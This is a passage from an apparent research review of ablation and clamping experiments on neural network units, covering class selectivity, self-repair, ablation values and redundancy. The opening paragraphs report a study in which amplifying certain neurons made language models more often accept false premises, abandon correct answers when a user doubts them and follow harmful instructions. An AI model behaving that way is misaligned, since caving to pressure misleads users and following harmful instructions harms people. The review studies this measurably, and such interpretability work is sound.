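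Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models went along with a false premise, adopted false information from the prompt, gave up a correct answer when a user doubted it, or followed a harmful instruction. These rates generally rose with the factor, with an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 raised the rates by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Some models didn't follow the trend. As the factor increased, the smallest model gave in to a doubting user more often at first, then less often at high factors.

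Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote excessive compliance in general. They used random neurons as a control for detection but describe no such control for scaling, and tripling the activations of other highly active neurons might also weaken a model's resistance to bad prompts. Suppressing the neurons reduces performance only slightly, partly because the researchers tuned the selection to preserve performance on the trivia questions.

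A later attempt to change the rate of false answers failed. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) used a similar method, with a simpler measure of contribution, to select neurons for six kinds of question, including trivia, law, moral judgement and computer code. They scaled these neurons in three models on 200 new questions of each kind, and scaled random neurons by the same factors.

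Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, or about seven answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and changing random neurons had almost no effect either. Yet the same kind of classifier could tell false answers from true ones fairly well when it was trained on the kind of question it was tested on. Given one of each, it ranked the false answer as more suspect 78.3% of the time on average. When trained on another kind of question, it did so only 56.3% of the time.

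Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons can be used to detect false answers but not to change them. The earlier scaling experiment measured a different behaviour, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. In several of the six sets, a "hallucination" was also only a wrong answer to a classification task, such as misjudging the sentiment of a sentence about finance, which may have little to do with a tendency to comply with the user.

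Invented references are a narrower case. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct list academic papers from memory and checked each part of every reference. The model has about 1.77 million neurons, and they selected separate ones for errors in titles, authors, years, venues (the journal or conference) and DOIs (the codes that identify papers online). They repeated the selection 20 times on random halves of the data and kept only neurons chosen in over 60% of the runs.

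| Part of the reference | Neurons selected | Accuracy, intact model | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons × 4 | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

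Removing the neurons made titles and author lists about 6 points more accurate and venues about 6 points less accurate, while years and DOIs hardly changed. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so differences of 6 points could easily be due to chance.

The control is also hard to interpret. Chen, Quan and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the last column to the general disruption of removing neurons. But it would be strange if removing a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered accuracy on titles by 16 points, especially since removing random neurons made no difference in the experiments by Vaddi and Vaddi. Whatever the cause, the control's low scores make removing the selected neurons look better than it does when compared with the intact model.

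Multiplying the neurons by 4 had much larger effects. Accuracy on the intended part fell in all five cases, but accuracy on other parts changed too. Amplifying the title neurons also lowered accuracy on authors to zero and on DOIs to 2.4%, although the output kept its required format. Amplifying the DOI neurons raised accuracy on years by 9 points and on venues by 11. The researchers tested random neurons only by setting them to zero, so some of the damage at a factor of 4 may come from amplifying any neurons that strongly.

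## How the two sets of results fit together

A unit can have almost no effect on a network's average performance and still control one particular thing the network does. Zhou and colleagues made this point when they called their results "compatible" with those of Morcos and colleagues. Simple arithmetic explains much of this compatibility, but it doesn't account for everything Morcos and colleagues found.

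### Averaging over classes

When every class has the same number of test images, the overall accuracy drop is the mean of the class drops. Removing the bed unit lowered the scene classifier's accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but these losses lower the average over 365 classes by only (23 + 15)/365 = 0.10 points. Removing the waterfall unit lowered accuracy on its own class by 50 points, which lowers the average by 0.14 points. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, if removing a unit took accuracy on one class from 100% to zero and left the others unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by just 0.1 points.

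Removing a unit that helps a little with every class can lower overall accuracy more than removing a unit that helps a lot with one class. Suppose a network has 100 equally common classes. If removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 40 points on one class and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points. If removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class, overall accuracy falls by 1 point.

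| Unit removed | Largest class drop (points) | Overall drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 | 0.4 |
| Unselective | 1 | 1.0 |

In a layer of units like these, selectivity would correlate negatively with overall importance and positively with the maximum class accuracy drop. Zhou and colleagues found both correlations in AlexNet.

However, the result depends on the number of classes. With 10 classes instead of 100, the selective unit's 40-point loss would lower overall accuracy by 4 points, and that unit would be the more important one. The two units would tie at 40 classes.

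MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, so a unit that ruined one class would noticeably change the average, and averaging can't explain the results there. In the small MNIST network that Meyes and colleagues studied, for example, unit 19 mattered mainly to the digit 1, yet removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Morcos and colleagues also measured loss, which has no upper limit. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If removing a unit cut that probability from 0.9 to 0.01 for every image of one class, the loss on those images would rise by ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5, and the average over ten classes would rise by 0.45.

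The correlations of 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that removing most of the highly selective units in those networks did little damage even to the class each unit responded to most. Something other than averaging, such as redundancy between units, must explain this.

Leavitt and Morcos give a different reason for the small overall effects that Zhou and colleagues found. They say that gains on other classes often offset the losses. This explanation isn't needed for the bed unit. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, or about 73 percentage points summed over 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points, so the other classes must also have lost accuracy on balance, or changed little in total if rounding exaggerates the drop.

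Gains on other classes can matter more when there are few classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) examines a general-purpose audio model on a dataset of ten music genres. The researchers selected class-specific neurons with an entropy measure like the one for language neurons, then switched off 26 shared by classical music and jazz. This lowered accuracy on both genres, which the intact model had always classified correctly, and had a clearer targeted effect than switching off random neurons. But accuracy on country and pop improved, presumably because the model had been mistaking some of those tracks for classical music or jazz.

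Experiments on generators mostly avoid the averaging problem because they measure the relevant behaviour directly. When Bau and colleagues turned off 20 tree units, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, but the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Measuring only realism would have made the tree units seem unimportant.

### Pure detectors that score low on class selectivity

The experiments also differ in which units they count as selective. Suppose a unit responds only to trees, and trees appear in 182 of the 365 scene classes. The unit averages 4 for each of those classes and 0 for the other 183. Its highest class average is 4, and its mean over the remaining 364 classes is 181 × 4/364 = 1.99, so

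class selectivity = (4 − 1.99) / (4 + 1.99) = 0.34

This score is low even though the unit responds only to trees. In general, when there are many classes, a unit that responds equally to a fraction p of them and not at all to the rest has a class selectivity of about (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| Share of classes that contain the concept | Class selectivity of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
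| 25% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.05 |

For a perfect detector, the index measures how few classes contain the concept. It doesn't measure whether the unit responds to only one concept, so the earlier unit that responds to both cats and dogs could score 0.80.

The tree unit would rank as fairly unselective by class selectivity, even though it responds to only one kind of thing. If removing it did a lot of damage, that would look like evidence against the importance of selective units. This may well have affected real rankings, since Bau and colleagues found that the units that mattered to many scene classes also best matched human concepts.

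Still, selective units aren't important overall, even when selectivity is measured for concepts instead of classes. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, removing units that matched a concept well tended to reduce overall accuracy less, just as removing class-selective units did.

The results differ for simple visual features. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment by Ukita (2018), who measured how strongly units in convolutional networks preferred edges at a particular angle. Removing strongly orientation-selective units harmed accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. According to Amjad and colleagues, this was true in the early layers, while removing units from deeper layers had little effect.

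Edges at any given angle occur in almost every kind of image, so an edge detector can be useful for all classes and still have a class selectivity near zero. Morcos and colleagues thought their result might extend to features, since a class is itself a very abstract feature. Ukita's experiment is evidence that the result doesn't extend to all features.

### Weak correlations and strong individual units

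A correlation across all units describes a general trend, and individual units can be strong exceptions when the trend is weak. Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 50 are selective. Removing any one of five selective units lowers accuracy on some class by 50 points, and removing any of the other 95 units has no effect. Every unit that matters is selective, but the correlation between selectivity and damage is only 0.23, because removing any of the other 45 selective units does no damage. If removing any one of five unselective units also lowered accuracy on some class by 50 points, the correlation would fall to zero, but the five selective units would be just as important.

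In AlexNet, the correlation between class selectivity and the maximum class accuracy drop is about this size. Barrett and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the original paper by Morcos and colleagues, put it at about −0.22. (The minus sign again comes from how Zhou and colleagues plotted drops.) They call this relatively weak, and observe that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes while many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues had listed it among "particularly strong negative correlations". A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation, so "weak" describes the trend better, but a weak trend across units is not evidence against the result for the waterfall unit.

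Morcos and colleagues allowed for this possibility in an appendix, where they say that some directions may well matter more than others and that it may be possible to predict which ones. They claim only that class selectivity is a poor way to predict this.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a clear case in which selective features had strong effects, but greater selectivity didn't go with larger effects. It studied ten features that a sparse autoencoder found in a language model, so these are directions rather than single units. Each feature responded mainly to one first name, and ablating any of them had an effect of at least 0.30 on the paper's scale. The more selective features tended to have smaller effects. The feature for "Sid" had a selectivity ratio of 321 to 1 and an effect of 0.34, while the one for "Carol" had a ratio of about 14 to 1 and an effect of 0.60. The correlation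 was −0.56, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level with only ten features. All ten were chosen for being highly selective, so the result doesn't show how they compare with unselective features.

Measurement noise can weaken a correlation further. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored how much individual neurons contribute to a language model's reasoning, once on each half of a dataset. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.059, compared with 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100.

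If random error is the cause, these figures limit how well anything could predict the scores. A score that correlates with a repeat of itself at r is expected to correlate with anything else at no more than √r. The limit is √0.059 = 0.24 for single neurons and √0.781 = 0.88 for groups of 100, so even a perfect predictor of single neurons' true importance would correlate only weakly with their measured scores. The effect of removing a unit is probably easier to measure in a small image classifier, so noise may not have affected the 2018 correlations much. Scoring the same units separately on two halves of the test images would show how much it did.

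### Other published explanations

Amjad and colleagues attribute the conflict to ranking units from different layers together, which produces the Simpson's paradox described earlier. They also point out that ranking by selectivity could fail within a single layer. If one class is so easy to recognise that every unit in the layer is most selective for it, the ranking measures only how well units separate that class from the rest, not how well they separate the remaining classes from one another. A network that kept only its top-ranked units might then recognise just one class. Overall accuracy depends on covering all the classes, and a unit's score doesn't show which classes the other units already cover.

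Hayne and colleagues emphasise the size of a unit's output. Setting a weakly active unit to zero barely changes what later layers receive, however selective the unit is. They suggest that the correlation in AlexNet was weak because ranking units by selectivity alone groups strongly active units with weakly active ones.

In Hayne and colleagues' results, damage generally dropped off sharply outside the most selective and most active group of units. Each group held only a sixteenth of a layer's units, and a correlation is a poor summary of an effect confined to so few. However, they measured selectivity as a difference between average activations, not as a ratio, so their measure already favours active units. Their results therefore don't show how well the original index would do in combination with activity.

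None of this clearly explains why selective feature maps in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network mattered less than unselective ones in the same layer. The best explanation may be Ranadive and colleagues' idea that selective units in early layers are left over from the start of training, but their evidence comes from a different network trained on ImageNet.

Other disagreements come from how later papers describe the experiments. Leavitt and Morcos call two results from text models "challenging to reconcile". Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues found that removing units selective for grammar did more damage than removing less selective ones, while Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing the sentiment unit had little effect. But Dalvi and colleagues left the rest of their translation system unchanged, so it could not adapt to the loss. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier, which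 could learn to use other units, and never ablated the sentiment unit in the language model itself. Hayne and colleagues also cite Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment as an ablation that caused negligible harm.

The two 2018 image-classifier studies, by Morcos and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, both tested whether class selectivity predicts damage. The main difference is that Zhou and colleagues measured the damage to each class as well as the overall damage. Chen and colleagues, in their work on connection weights, blur this difference by saying that Morcos and colleagues used class selectivity as a proxy for importance, while Zhou and colleagues used the drop in class accuracy.

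### Claims that hold up and claims that go too far

Zhou and colleagues and Kanda and colleagues both confirmed the central finding of Morcos and colleagues that, in image classifiers, class selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters to overall performance. This finding may not apply to large groups of units in language models. Using five random sets of other neurons as a comparison, Dravid and colleagues found that removing their relatively selective Rosetta Neurons made text prediction much worse overall.

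The suggestion that selectivity is harmful went beyond the 2018 data. Leavitt and Morcos got mixed results when they tested it by comparing convolutional networks trained with a penalty on class selectivity to networks trained normally.

| Network and dataset | Change in average class selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
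| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Down about 2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | Down about 1% |

Some of the selectivity that ResNet18 normally learns seems to be harmful. In the other two networks, selectivity was mostly unnecessary but not harmful. Rewarding selectivity during training made all three networks less accurate.

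Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the penalty had just moved class selectivity from single units into mixtures of units. They searched for the mixtures with the highest class selectivity, and the selectivity of these mixtures also fell as the penalty grew stronger. The networks had learned to work with less class selectivity in both single units and mixtures, although the selectivity of mixtures changed little in the last two convolutional layers.

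These experiments test what a network needs in order to learn, not what a normally trained network relies on. They also leave concept selectivity largely untested. A perfect detector for something found in half of the classes has a class selectivity of about 0.33, close to the 0.35 that ResNet18 averaged without any penalty. Even an average of 0.22 is compatible with units that detect things found in about two thirds of the classes.

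The warning that studying selective units may be misleading applies to anyone who assumes that a highly selective unit must matter to the network as a whole. It's less relevant to someone who wants to know why a classifier fails on bedrooms, because the bed unit may be a large part of the reason.

The experiments on control show that some selective units, or small sets of them, strongly affect the behaviour that matches their selectivity, but not that most selective units do. The correlation that Zhou and colleagues found is too weak to support their claim that highly selective units are "crucial for recognizing specific classes".

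How researchers chose the units also matters. They found the ski resort units and the LSTM's number units by searching for the units whose removal did the most damage. Such a search finds important units whether or not selectivity predicts importance. The tree units in the church generator and the face units that Prince and colleagues removed are better evidence that it does, because the researchers chose them by their responses.

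In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos argue that proving something exists rarely shows whether it matters to how a network works. But they hold up GAN dissection as a good example because it tested the causal prediction that changing certain units would change particular objects in the picture, instead of only showing a correlation.

They also propose a stricter test of whether selective units matter. If a network needs single units that respond to curves, removing one should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing a more selective unit should lower it more. If the network instead represents curves across many units, removing a direction that is selective for curves should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit.

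Hayne and colleagues came close to the single-unit part of this test, but they used groups of units instead of single units, and classes instead of features. Zhou and colleagues tested random directions, which aren't selective for anything in particular, so their results can't settle the other part. The full test would measure damage only on images that contain the feature, so that averaging over unrelated classes couldn't hide it. It would also include every unit with some selectivity for the feature, not just the most striking examples.

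## What removing and forcing units can and cannot show

In the test that Leavitt and Morcos proposed, as in every experiment in this report, a researcher changes a unit, sees whether the output changes, and infers whether the network uses the unit to produce that output. The inference can be wrong, because ablation can make an important unit look useless, and both ablation and clamping can give a unit a role that it doesn't normally have.

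### When the rest of the network makes up the loss

Ablating a component may have little effect because the component does little, or because other parts of the network make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how often this compensation happens in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so they could calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much its addition raised the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far the score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond.

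The total effect should be at least as large, since ablating a layer also disrupts later layers that rely on it. On 1,209 factual prompts, it was usually smaller. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

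*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same effect when single attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer, are ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the missing 0.3 is self-repair. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the prediction improved without the head.

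Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup parts. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it calculates the final scores. Suppose the correct word scores 15, and a head that contributes 0.5 is removed. The score should fall to 14.5. But if the removal also makes the residual stream 2% smaller, the rescaling multiplies what remains by about 1.02, and the score is 14.8. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. Researchers can prevent it by holding the scaling factor at its original value during the ablation.

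Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier component writes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects and the score falls by 0.3, which is a fair measure of the head's net contribution. A small drop is more misleading if a backup activates only after the head is removed, because we then learn nothing from the drop about how the intact network reaches its answer.

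Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly cancellation. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried over half of the total effect on the verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron carried 52.7%. They then varied the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should show a flat response followed by a jump. For 68 of the 81, the response was instead close to a straight line:

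contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal: 1 normally, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the later unit contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is fixed. γ was negative for 52 of the 68 units, so these units opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. The evidence covers one task and one word of output, and the researchers picked units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

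Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, offer a remedy that works whichever account is right. Their main example is a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", mainly through three attention heads that copy the name. Removing all three changes Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. To find such heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice:

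growth = effect of ablating it with the main heads gone − effect of ablating it in the intact model

This growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model alone. The figure fell to 40% when the three heads removed were other ones whose removal did similar damage, so the method finds backups for the particular heads removed. The method requires researchers to know the main heads in advance.

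The same kind of redundancy exists among single neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". After the words "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". To see how the six jointly produce this effect, they silenced nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, then removed every possible combination of the six. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how far the prediction moved from the intact model's.

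| Removed from the group of six | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest of the six neurons held the divergence to 0.68 when kept without the other five, even though all six would look useless if judged one at a time. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction for redundancy and have to test each group.

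Finding the groups is the hard part. Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions across ten million prompts. On 10.3% of new prompts, they found a group that was necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. Randomly assembled groups met both conditions about 3% of the time. Predictions on many of the remaining prompts may depend on groups the method missed, or on no small group at all.

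### What to put in a unit's place

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance, because the network has to run with some value in the unit's place, and that value can cause errors of its own. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for every indoor photograph and 20 for every outdoor one. Fixing it at any constant removes the difference, but fixing it at 10 also gives later layers a false signal that every outdoor scene is indoors. Fixing it at 0 or at the mean, 15, gives them a value that never occurred in training.

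Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of false or unfamiliar information "spoofing". Every constant deletes the same information, so if one constant does more damage than another, spoofing must be the reason. They therefore use the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss with the component fixed at a

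The loss here measures how far the predictions differ from the intact model's. Li and Janson applied optimal ablation to attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resample ablation, which uses the component's value on a randomly chosen other input. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods therefore came from the substitute value. Optimal ablation may not eliminate spoofing, though, since even the best constant can carry some false information.

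Morcos and colleagues ablated growing numbers of feature maps in CIFAR-10 networks, fixing them either at zero or at their means. Zero did less damage, the reverse of what Li and Janson usually found. The ReLU function probably explains the difference. A unit that outputs 10 for a tenth of inputs and 0 for the rest has a mean of 1, which it may never produce, while 0 is its normal resting value. Fixing hundreds of such units at their means would switch them all on weakly at once. Many parts of a transformer have no such resting value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for them.

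*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A component that adds the same amount for every input could therefore seem vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. The zero-ablation result would show that the model depends on that constant amount, which is no evidence that the component is selective.

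The choice of method matters less in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate units selected for grammar in several language models. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, because the units' average activations were already close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, the model family that Li and Janson used, so the gaps they found may be larger than usual.

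The same work shows why random units are a necessary comparison. Mean ablation of the grammar units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%. The experiment therefore supports attributing only the difference of 2.06%, about a quarter of the drop, to the grammar units specifically.

Another remedy is to take the substitute value from a matched input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, replaces each neuron's activation with its value on an alternative input, and repeats the main comparison with zero and mean ablation as a check.

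Matched values also let researchers measure how much signal an ablation removes, as Ahmad and colleagues do. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The midpoint, 3, carries no signal either way, so λ is 1 at 4, 0 at 3 and −1 at 2. Zero ablation gives λ = −3, so it replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" three times as strong. If the neuron's mean over the dataset is 3.5, mean ablation gives λ = 0.5 and leaves half the signal in place. The same ablation therefore has a different strength for every pair of statements. To remove the signal exactly, researchers have to use each pair's midpoint.

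Setting a unit to a value it takes on normal inputs can still create a combination of activations that no normal input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two units whose normal activations all lie within a circle. If the circle is centred on the origin and has a radius of 1, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Copying the first unit's value from the first pair into the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The new combination is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also trigger computations that normal inputs never do.

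### Reaching the right output by the wrong route

Clamping a unit shows that the chosen value is enough to change the output in the cases tested. It doesn't show that the network normally produces the output that way. Suppose unit A never exceeds 10 on real photographs, and a later unit that draws trees switches on only when A exceeds 15. Clamping A at 20 would produce a tree every time, although A has never caused one in normal use. The same doubt applies to the translation unit that Anthony Bau and colleagues set to −50 to change the tense of Chinese verbs.

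Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had relied on them.

Checking how far the altered activations are from normal ones did not work as a safeguard. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures ranked a wrong-route success above a right-route one only 21% to 46% of the time, worse than guessing. In their own test, Liu and Chen repeat the intervention while keeping later neurons within the ranges they occupy in normal runs that give the same answer. If the answer loses much of its lead, it depended on abnormal activity.

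This test was right 82% to 100% of the time when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, it was right 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test helped in only some of those cases.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, a method that deliberately avoided the main directions the model uses relied on such neurons for about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement. These experiments changed whole activation lists or directions rather than single units, so the rates may not apply to clamping.

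The simplest precaution with a single unit is to force it to a value it takes when the output occurs naturally. GAN dissection, for example, sets door units to their average activation where doors appear. Researchers can then ablate the same units on inputs where the output occurs without forcing. If the output still occurs and no other part of the network has compensated, the network was producing it some other way.

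### Retraining answers a different question

Training a new classifier without a unit tests what the remaining units encode, not how the original network uses them. Suppose units A and B carry identical information about beds, but the network's output depends only on A. If A is ablated, the network can no longer recognise bedrooms. A new classifier trained on B alone can recognise them as well as one trained on A, because training gives B a weight it didn't have in the original network. So Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers can't show whether the language model needs its sentiment unit.

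Retraining a classifier is still useful after an ablation has done damage. If the retrained classifier succeeds, the information was available and the original network failed to use it. If the classifier fails, the information may be gone, although a more powerful classifier might find it. To measure how much the network relies on the ablated units, researchers have to keep all the weights fixed and score the network's own output.

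Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablating a unit in a finished network can't show whether the network had to learn selectivity, since the other units developed with that unit present. They therefore penalised class selectivity during training. In a follow-up, the penalty made networks more robust to naturally corrupted images. A network trained without the penalty may still use its selective units.

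### One unit, a set or a direction

The effect of changing one unit can disappear when others change with it. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, look for sets of units that matter jointly. They reduce each unit to two states, written +1 for on and −1 for off, and calculate for each set S:

coefficient of S = average of (output × product of the states of the units in S)

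In the earlier example of two units and two classes, the class is A if exactly one unit is on. If the output is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, each unit alone has a coefficient of 0, but the pair has a coefficient of −1. The method finds sets with large coefficients without checking every set, and discards units that duplicate others already in the set.

Reing and colleagues applied it to one layer of a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to classify emotions. They tested the resulting sets of neurons on 6,400 sentences by switching active neurons to zero and inactive ones to their mean. Changing at least one of the sets altered the model's classification 32.4% of the time.

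In one example from Reing and colleagues, a sentence praised the hosts of a podcast about horror films, although its writer was not a horror fan. Changing neuron 700 altered the predicted sentiment. Changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together left the prediction unchanged, as did changing all three plus a fourth neuron. Reing and colleagues explain that the changes to 436 and 744 counteracted the change to 700.

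Simple addition can produce this pattern. Suppose a sentence counts as positive if the neurons' contributions total more than zero. Neuron 700 adds 3, neurons 436 and 744 together subtract 3, and everything else adds 1, so the total is 1. Removing neuron 700 lowers the total to −2 and changes the answer, but removing all three leaves it at 1. Neuron 700 therefore matters only while the other two are active, whereas each of the six neurons in the group for "an" mattered only when others were missing.

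Changing neurons individually and changing them as a group gave different results in only 0.96% of cases, and Reing and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Testing single units and sets on the same inputs would at least show when the results differ.

A unit may also be only part of a direction that matters more. Suppose a layer allows negative activations, and two units combine information about curves and fur:

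unit A = curves + fur, unit B = curves − fur

An image with a curve value of 5 and a fur value of 1 gives activations of 6 for A and 4 for B. Ablating A leaves B at 4, which still carries some information about curves, mixed with information about fur. Removing the direction that weights A and B equally subtracts 5 from each and leaves 1 and −1. An image with the same fur value and no curves also gives 1 and −1, so the removal erases all the information about curves and preserves the information about fur. In this layer, an experiment limited to single units would underestimate how much the network depends on a representation of curves.

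Leavitt and Morcos address this with what they call their strong hypothesis, which they build up from weaker claims. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to be proved wrong (a DNN is a deep neural network). The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but confirming it would give little evidence about whether they matter. Predicting that ablating them lowers accuracy is better, because it tests whether they have a causal effect. The strong version, described in the previous section, also compares single units with selective directions.

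Single units are themselves directions, so a search over all directions will find one at least as selective as the best unit on the images used for the search. A fair comparison of units and directions would measure the damage on new images. It would also use changes of similar size, since removing a direction may alter the layer's activations more than ablating one unit does.

### How far to trust a striking example

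Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be most sceptical of the results that feel most intuitive. Researchers need to test three assumptions that a vivid example encourages: that the unit usually behaves as it does in the example, that it handles a distinct part of the task, and that other units work the same way.

A program that searches for a neuron's ideal input can find the correct answer and still give a false idea of what the neuron detects. For example, a neuron might respond to random noise, like the static on an old television. The search might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron.

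The remedy is to measure the effect and show where the example falls among the others. The waterfall unit's 50-point drop is more informative alongside the finding that over half of the units in its layer caused a drop of more than 10 points on some class. Without the 0.96% figure, the podcast sentence would suggest that neurons routinely cancel one another out.

Leavitt and Morcos praise GAN dissection as a causal test. It also counts pixels over many generated pictures, so its evidence doesn't depend on a few well-chosen images. The choice of ablation value and compensation by other units can still affect its results. Compensation may be another reason the conference-room chairs remained after twenty units were removed.
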